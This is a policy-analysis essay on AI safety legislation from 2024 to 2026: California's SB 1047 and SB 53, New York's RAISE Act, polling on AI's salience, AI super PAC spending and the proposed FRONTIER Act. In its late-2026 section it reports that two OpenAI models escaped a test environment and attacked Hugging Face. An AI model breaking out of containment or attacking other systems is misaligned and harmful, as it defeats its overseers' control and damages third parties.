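### What California dropped after the 2024 veto

No AI catastrophe had happened when Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down completely and a yearly outside audit. They could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm and Encode Justice, a youth group, co-sponsored the bill.

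California's SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic obtained some amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it regulated models by their size without considering how risky their uses were.

Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores, which still forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to replace most of its text with language close to California's. The changes removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

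| | California 2024 (vetoed) | California 2025 | New York 2025, as signed | Illinois 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | From 2028 |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No | No | No |

The parts that survived added little to the companies' burden, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all voluntarily published safety plans before any state required them. SB 53 mainly made those promises legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it can hardly protect large developers from competition by start-ups. The evidence fits Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, softened as Peltzman expected, better than it fits client politics.

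In 2026 Illinois legislators passed the first state law to bring back outside audits. According to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, OpenAI endorsed the bill after opposing similar ones. Two years earlier, companies had opposed a package that included both audits and a ban on release. Audits may have become easier to accept once the ban was gone. OpenAI also said it hoped that a few large states would set a national standard.

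Of the handful of other states that considered such bills in the first half of 2026, only Illinois passed a full one. Connecticut kept only the protection for employees who report dangers. Congress had considered bills on catastrophic risk but had not passed any. Every law that passed had a sponsor, but having one is far from enough, so prediction 5 is a weak guide to where a law will pass.

The EU's AI Act is a stronger challenge to the prediction. Since August 2025 it has required the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue. France, Germany and Italy tried and failed in late 2023 to replace these duties with self-regulation. Parliament's negotiators, who insisted on binding rules, count as an official sponsor,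 but the result went well beyond the "promises, reports and voluntary tests" that the prediction would lead us to expect. The delay agreed in 2026 did not affect these duties.

### The state laws that Trump's order spares

In the summer of 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried to ban states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the opposition after a compromise broke down, saying the ban would let technology companies go on exploiting children.

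President Trump tried again by executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to consider withholding broadband money from states with onerous AI laws. He also told officials to draft a federal law that would preempt, or override, state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI.

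This is an unusually direct political test of prediction 1, because an administration hostile to state AI rules had to write down which ones it would leave alone. It put children's safety first. The order criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name. In March 2026 the White House published the policies it wanted Congress to adopt. According to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), the administration defended them by citing Colorado's law and New York's RAISE Act as examples of what was wrong with state rules. The administration thus left alone laws that protect identifiable victims and targeted the best-known laws on scattered harm (Colorado's) and catastrophe (New York's).

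The test is weakened by the fact that the exemption limits only the federal law that officials were to draft, not the instruction to sue states. Ideology could also explain the list, because Republicans already disliked anti-discrimination rules and supported protecting children online. Still, the 99 to 1 vote suggests that the exemption was partly a political concession, since the earlier ban had failed when senators could accuse its supporters of abandoning children.

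The order's effect on the states is hard to separate from other influences. By July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws, down from 39 by July 2025, and the new laws tended to cover child safety, data centres and consumer protection. Brennen thinks the order helped to shape this mix, though he expects chatbots and data centres would have attracted attention anyway. He found that states with more federal broadband money at risk were slightly less likely to have legislated, but he expected that gap mostly to reverse once California acted. The threat to withhold money therefore explains little. The administration's hostility may also have encouraged some rules. Brennen and colleagues credit the attempted ban with prompting several Democratic states to pursue strong AI laws, including RAISE.

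### Which predictions held

Prediction 1 was accurate for harms with identifiable victims, which received the most laws, the largest majorities and the only exemption of their kind. It does not explain why, in 2025, every broad bill against algorithmic discrimination failed while two laws on frontier models passed, even though discrimination already has victims, such as rejected job applicants, and an AI catastrophe does not yet. The most likely reason is that the frontier laws required a few very rich companies to do roughly what they had already promised, while the discrimination bills would have required thousands of businesses to do something new.

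Prediction 2 held for Colorado, for the EU's postponed duties and for most attempts to regulate the use of AI in hiring. It failed where unions had organised the people at risk. Its ten-year test does not apply yet, because no AI product has been on sale long enough since good evidence of its harm emerged.

The chatbot and fake-image laws match prediction 3 in timing and content. No focusing event prompted Colorado's law or the state laws on frontier models. The legislature dismantled Colorado's ambitious law before it took effect, while the frontier laws survived because they required less. This is consistent with the idea that public alarm protects strict laws, but there are too few cases to draw a firm conclusion. It is too early to test prediction 4.

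Party ideology explains part of the pattern that visibility does not. Chatbot laws have passed under both parties, but only states that Democrats control have passed full laws on frontier models. Democrats also controlled Colorado when it passed its AI law.

The theory that officials follow expert estimates fits the evidence less well. In *Regulating AI: Where U.S. State Policy and HCI (Mis)align*, Migineishvili and colleagues analysed reports from 18 state committees set up to study AI. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed the benefits of AI in each of nine areas, such as health or transport, and did the same for the risks. Benefits scored higher in every area. On government services, for instance, the reports scored 30 out of a possible 36 for benefits and 21 for risks, and no committee mentioned any risk in agriculture.

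The researchers then compared the committees' concerns with a database of academic and technical papers on AI risk. About 13% of the committees mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the papers. None of the committees mentioned AI pursuing goals of its own, but 48% of the papers did. The comparison favours the papers because the database's compilers chose them for listing risks. Most of the committees also reported before the chatbot lawsuits and the frontier laws.

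The topics committees discussed also predicted little about what legislatures did. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61% of the reports, nearly as often as in the papers, but the broad bills against discrimination collapsed. Mass harm appeared in very few reports, yet California, New York and Illinois passed laws on it.

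## Do voters care enough about AI to change the outcome?

Most Americans already support almost any AI safety rule a legislator could propose. In a September 2026 poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, while only about half wanted it to prioritize promoting innovation (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

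The support extends to binding rules. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89% wanted companies to be required to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. AIPI is an advocacy group and may have chosen questions that favored its side, but academic pollsters got similar answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

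Most of these questions mention no downside. One exception is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. But it is easy to accept slower development in a survey, because few people can say what they would lose by it.

### From 1% to more than half

None of these figures measures salience. Pollsters have tried to measure it in several ways, and the strictest make people choose between issues. Echelon Insights asked voters to pick the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16 (*June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline*, 2026). The Pew Research Center asked registered voters to name, without a list, the one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, *As the 2026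 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026).

Looser questions let people call every issue important, as in the AP-NORC poll summarised in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Pollsters used both kinds of question after the congressional elections of 3 November. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives exit-poll results on how much data centres mattered. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, on what drove people's votes.

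| Poll (2026) | Question | Answer for AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | Biggest issue facing the country | 1%, or 4% with second choices | Cost of living: 29%, or 46% |
| Pew (Daniller and colleagues), July | One issue candidates should talk about, with no list | Under 4% | Economy: 29% |
| AP-NORC (EconoTimes), October | Which issues are among the most important to your vote | 35% | Economy: 85% |
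| Cygnal (Mills), November | What drove your vote | 1%, in last place | Not reported |
| CBS News exit poll, November | How much AI data centres mattered to your vote | A major factor for over half | Not the most crucial issue |

Salience is relative, so polls that force people to choose between issues measure it better. In the AP-NORC poll, the shares for the economy, the cost of living, health care, the Iran war and AI add up to 337%, so the average person rated more than three of those five issues as among the most important. Someone who picks AI along with three other issues may never base a vote on it.

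Christian Britschgi disputes this reading in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In an October poll for NBC News, 3% of respondents named AI data centres as the country's most important issue, and he points out that nobody would have done so in 2024. He also says that many of the voters who chose the cost of living were angry about electricity bills, which they blame on data centres. That is plausible, and 3% is a large share for a new issue. But he concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. He attributes this to candidates of both parties having turned against data centres.

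Congressional staff seem to have judged voters' priorities accurately. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, senior staffers chose the three issues they expected to matter most to Americans in November. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. State legislators underestimated how much voters cared about disaster preparedness, but AI bills can stall even if nobody on Capitol Hill has made a similar mistake.

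### Voters who expect extinction and rank it low

The widest gap between worry and priority appears in a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two.

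These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the true difference could be somewhat larger or close to zero, but expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on what people wanted politicians to deal with first.

One explanation is that many of the 27% who answered "likely" don't believe it in the way they believe their rent will go up. Jain and his colleagues think the danger stays theoretical for people until it affects their own lives, as Wiener's unavailability heuristic would also predict. They note that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI is already most common. Voters may also see nobody to vote for. In Pew's July survey,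 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI, the highest figure for any of the 12 policy areas listed.

Jain expects opinion to move quickly if the danger becomes real, and he draws a comparison with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022.

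### Do political messages move people to act?

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether campaigners could close the gap by talking about AI more. The study's 11,418 respondents in the United States, Germany and Italy knew little about AI and automation, were pessimistic about jobs and wanted the government to intervene. They were then shown competing political arguments about the technology's economic effects, and the study measured both their policy views and whether they signed petitions on Change.org.

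The messages shifted policy preferences in the direction each argument favoured, but made people less willing to take part in political action and lowered support for the more extreme petitions. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have good reason to hesitate before making AI a bigger issue. Perhaps an argument about an unfamiliar technology mostly reminds people how uncertain they are. The messages dealt with jobs and incomes, so the result may not carry over to catastrophic risk. Reading one message in a survey is also very different from following a campaign for months. Still, signing petitions became less common, even though it takes less effort than almost any other political act.

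The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe and did not lower concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the idea that the two causes compete for public sympathy. They can still compete for a place on the agenda, because a person can name only one biggest issue and a legislature has time for only a few bills. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, which Jain's poll suggests is a weak guide to priorities.

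### What the election money bought

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on a race if they do not coordinate with the candidate. The super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

Most of the money came from two rival networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition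 that none of it goes to elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, by Sledge's count, including more than $21 million for or against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future opposed him, and Public First spent more to support him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so another supporter of regulation won the industry's most expensive fight. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), a Bores supporter said the backlash against the attacks had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of the seat.

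The table lists some of the other races, mostly from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules. White calls the Alliance for a Better Future a conservative AI group.

| Race | AI money | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: more than $4 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
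| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
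| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

Every losing candidate in the table was a Republican, in a year when Democrats won almost every close race, so the results are weak evidence of whether AI money helped or hurt. The wins are also weak evidence, because most of the roughly $10 million that Leading the Future spent on the general election went to safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. It modelled itself on the cryptocurrency industry, whose main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

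The advertisements are better evidence of what the industry thinks of public opinion. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* observes that the crypto industry's advertisements did not try to persuade anyone that crypto was important. Some advertisements against Bores attacked his old job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, instead of his AI law. One advertisement in Kansas was an exception. It promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit", and the senator it supported lost. Opponents were more willing to mention AI. Annie Andrews, who won in South Carolina, called her rival "Data Center Darline".

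### Quiet about models, loud about buildings

Culpepper expects business to prevail when a policy has broad support but few voters treat it as a priority. By a rough calculation, a legislator risks few votes by siding with the companies. If 250,000 people vote in a House district and 4% of them, as in Echelon's poll, put AI first or second among the country's problems, that is 10,000 voters. If they divide over required reviews as AIPI's respondents did, about 6,500 want them and 2,200 do not. The difference is 4,300 votes, or 1.7% of the total, even if all of them vote on this issue alone. That could decide a close race, but most seats are not close.

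Public attention has gone to data centres instead. On 3 November their opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Mills reports that Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. Much like a leaking waste dump in 1987, a data centre has an address, an owner and neighbours. People in Cygnal's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" places where "nobody actually works".

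Business is losing the fight over data centres, as Culpepper would expect on such a prominent issue. But the voters who oppose data centres mostly want lower electricity bills, less strain on water supplies and a say over local land, and a county can give them all of that without anyone testing a model for dangerous abilities. Opposing data centres may lead some of them to care about other AI rules later, but so far there is more evidence of the opposition than of that happening.

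The industry's division is a better reason to doubt that companies will simply get what they want through quiet politics. Governments in Culpepper's cases could play firms off against one another, and two groups of AI donors have just spent tens of millions of dollars on opposite sides. But the two groups may move closer together. After Bores lost, Leading the Future said it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". If both camps now say they accept federal rules, the remaining dispute is over who runs the tests, what happens when a model fails and which state laws survive, and hardly any voters are following those details.

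## Why did catastrophic AI risk reach governments before any catastrophe?

In 2026, the Commerce Department forced a company to withdraw two AI models, leading developers signed an agreement with the president, and members of Congress promoted several competing bills. In January, prediction 5 would have implied little federal action on AI that year, because few American voters treat AI as a priority and no AI catastrophe has happened.

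### June to December 2026

The Institute for Law & AI connects a change in the Trump administration's attitude with Mythos, an Anthropic model that appeared in April and was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. At the start of June the president signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

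On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had a draft on 4 June called the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent wrote to Congress to oppose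 overriding the state rules.

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That week Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version of their draft, the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

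Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Two weeks later, on 29 September, he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI.

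The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

### Which of these measures bind anyone?

| Measure | Type | Whom it binds |
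|---|---|---|
| June order's testing framework | Executive action inviting voluntary participation | Federal officials, but not companies |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Executive action under existing law | Anthropic, for 19 days |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | Nobody in law |
| FRONTIER Act and its rivals | Bills | Nobody, unless Congress passes one |
| State laws on frontier models and the EU's AI Act | Statute | Frontier developers |

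The only measure on this list that the federal government could enforce against a frontier developer in 2026 was an export control, a tool Congress created for other purposes. The voluntary measures may still have more force than they appear to have in the table, because a company that has watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market has good reason to accept a request. Trump made the same point in his September posts dismissing the danger: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

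But that power can't replace a rule, because developers can't tell in advance what will trigger it and the next president can decline to use it. Outsiders also can't check whether officials apply it evenly. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

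### What the bills would change

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the proposals in Congress. Its sponsors revised it in November, but this account describes the July version. That version covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

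The duties grow with the size of the developer. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would also need a public safety plan and a yearly outside audit. Developers with $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to assess their safety measures continuously.

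According to *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary can suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days, renewable, on a full one. The company can demand a hearing at which the secretary has to justify the order.

This would limit the government as well as the companies, because such orders would become the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. If the Commerce Department wanted to repeat its June action on those grounds, it would have to give written reasons, meet deadlines and defend itself before a judge.

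The verifiers' standard is looser than the emergency powers suggest. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer meets the standard if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer expects it to produce $50 billion of benefits. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the real chance is one in 100, the expected damage is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to tell those two probabilities apart, but the developer can forecast its sales. Pesticide regulators have had to weigh risks against benefits since 1972, but they had animal tests to help them estimate the risks.

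The Commerce Department could also raise the computing and spending thresholds, but the bill gives it no power to lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models will fall outside the law.

The other proposals differ most over who could stop a dangerous model.

- Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to take emergency action.
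- Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are drafting a "duty of care", under which developers would have to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block a release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions.
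- Senator John Kennedy wants a kill switch that the company itself controls, as Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models, including for loss of control.

Even a 45-day government suspension would cost a developer about $1.2 billion if it earned $10 billion a year from the suspended model. Officials would have no equally firm figure for a disaster they had prevented, so the imbalance that made FDA reviewers cautious about approving drugs would make officials cautious about intervening in AI.

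### Who put the risk on the agenda?

National security officials seem most likely to have started the process. The Commerce Department acted on 12 June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the employees wrote their letter or Amodei called for a slowdown. Officials already had models to examine. If a model finds a serious flaw in a widely used program, an expert can confirm it within days. Such a demonstration can partly serve the purpose that a victim serves in other fields, because it shows a particular company's product doing something dangerous.

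Security agencies are also used to preparing for attacks that have not happened, and they could act under existing law without waiting for Congress. This explains why the federal response began as executive action, much of it secret. Hawley said in September that the administration was already doing some testing "informally" and that he wanted to make sure it continued. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about what the models could do, not only about Anthropic. The main weakness of this explanation is that, because of the secrecy, outsiders have to infer the officials' reasons largely from the timing. The explanation also works better for cyberattacks and weapons than for a model escaping its developer's control, which export law does not obviously cover.

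Company insiders played a larger part from July onwards. Wilson's policy entrepreneurs were mostly outsiders like Ralph Nader, whereas Amodei runs one of the companies that his proposals would restrict. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

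The insiders' warnings clearly got politicians' attention. Roll Call described lawmakers responding to the industry's "dire warnings", and the accord followed within weeks. On 16 September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to act before "true catastrophes occur", according to the release *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), which cites both the warnings and the attack on Hugging Face. But no law followed. House Speaker Mike Johnson had told reporters the day before that companies could regulate themselves: "If they want to slow it down, they should."

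Olson's theory shows what is wrong with that argument. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, while everyone shares the benefit of the lower risk. Suppose five companies each think a two-month delay is worthwhile if all of them accept it. Each would still do best by continuing while the other four wait. Asking the government for a rule that binds them all is a sensible response, whatever the companies' motives.

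AI companies' support for regulation could also reflect client politics, in which an industry seeks rules that benefit it at the public's expense. This explains the content of the rules better than their timing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules, finds that the strictest state bills gained little support, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published on 2 June, would adopt the main state laws nationally and then override the states. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology criticises the blueprint because its government evaluator could examine a model before release but could not block its release.

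The companies had much the same interests in 2024, however, when OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's first bill. By 2026, companies without a federal law to rely on faced state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the June action had shown that federal officials could remove a product without a published standard. Companies may therefore prefer a predictable federal statute, even a fairly demanding one, to none. This is an inference from their incentives, and none of them has said that it changed its mind for this reason.

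Public pressure is the weakest explanation. If voters had been driving events, the weeks before the November elections would have been the best time to pass a law. But Everett and Gold reported in mid-September that the window for action before the elections was "essentially shut", and several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch. Broad support in the polls probably made it safer for politicians to talk about the risk, but it did not push them to vote on a law.

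The attack on Hugging Face may have mattered more than the polls. It does not quite meet Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, because OpenAI learned of it before the public did and could prepare its account. It was also a near miss, if the standard is mass death. Yet *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July post on the LessWrong forum, observed that AI oversight had far fewer sceptics than a week earlier. It also noted that the FRONTIER Act reflected seven weeks of work on the June draft. As with the 1938 drug law, the sponsors were already at work when an event made their case easier to understand.

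### Who is capturing whom?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He had accused Anthropic of the same thing a year earlier, saying the company was spreading fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups. Amodei replied at the time that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from California's law, and that start-ups were among its most important customers.

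The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act mostly support Amodei's reply. Suppose the safety plan and audit cost a company $20 million a year, or $60 million over three years. That would be 6% of development spending for a developer that has just reached $1 billion. For one that spends $10 billion, it would be 0.6%, plus the cost of a verifier. A start-up that has spent $100 million would be exempt from both the plan and the audit. So Sacks has a point about the few companies trying to catch up with the leaders, but not about start-ups in general.

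On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

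Requiring officials to go to court first would protect a company from a repeat of June. It would also take time, and a model that is already attacking other computers could do great damage while lawyers argued. Amodei's November proposals go further than the leaked draft because they would let the government block training as well as release. That may reflect the criticism, or the difference between what a chief executive writes in an essay and what the company's lobbyists think they can achieve.

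Both accusations use the word "capture". *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, which covers both accusations. Under this definition, it is not capture when companies lobby for a good rule, or when they lobby for a bad one and fail.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in January and February 2024, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, but most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One economist said that barriers to entry hardly mattered "when we're talking about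 billion-dollar training runs".

The interviewees also described how companies exert influence.

| Channel | Interviews that named it as important | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Arguing that rules would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a model was trained |
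| Status | 7 | Treating engineers who build AI as the only real experts |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing coverage that officials read |

Agenda-setting is the hardest of these to notice because nobody has to break a rule or give anyone money. Several interviewees worried that when companies publish their own safety plans, legislators start from those plans and never ask what else a law might require. California's 2025 law later fit that pattern, mainly making existing promises binding. A former congressional staffer described another method, moving the argument into technical detail, and compared arguing on those terms to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

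These interviews help explain how influence works, but they are weak evidence of how much it matters. The sample is small, the experts were describing other people's behaviour, and most of the events in the present dispute happened two years after the interviews. Experts named agenda-setting as important in 15 of the 17 interviews, but that does not show that it changed any particular bill.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, take a much harsher view and call on policymakers and the public to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 methods of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Companies and officials most often justified these practices by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape and that the national interest is at stake. Birhane and colleagues do not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their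 count depends on what journalists chose to cover. Still, the common arguments all favor fewer rules, which agrees with Wei's interviews. Johnson used one of these arguments in September when he warned that America would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium.

By Wei's definition, neither accusation against Anthropic is proved. Congress has not passed a law, so there is no federal statute that could have been captured. The voluntary accord is a better candidate for capture, since companies helped shape commitments that nobody can enforce. But a critic would also have to show that the government would have imposed something stronger without the companies' influence, and Trump's posts suggest he would not have.

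### What is left of prediction 5

Prediction 5 was wrong about attention in 2026 but has so far been right about law. Wiener's explanation of why people neglect unprecedented disasters still describes voters fairly well, but not security officials, engineers or the chief executives of AI companies, who worried about a catastrophe without having a past one to remember.

Federal results were close to the "promises, reports and voluntary tests" that the prediction implies. The export-control action was binding, but the prediction allows for binding action by an official body. This exception weakens the prediction. By December the cause's sponsors included members of both parties, several agencies, more than a thousand engineers and at least one large company, so almost any federal rule would now be consistent with the prediction.

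The harder test is whether strong sponsors can get a law passed at all. Six months is too short to tell, because the 1938 drug law took five years. If these sponsors are still active in January 2029, after another full Congress, and developers still face only promises and occasional executive orders, then having a sponsor matters less than predicted.

The FRONTIER Act has gained allies since June. Rep. Lori Trahan's office reports that the consumer group Public Knowledge backed it once its sponsors narrowed the override of state laws. Others want changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that employees would have no channel for reporting violations. The sponsors will soon have to start again, because the bill expires when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

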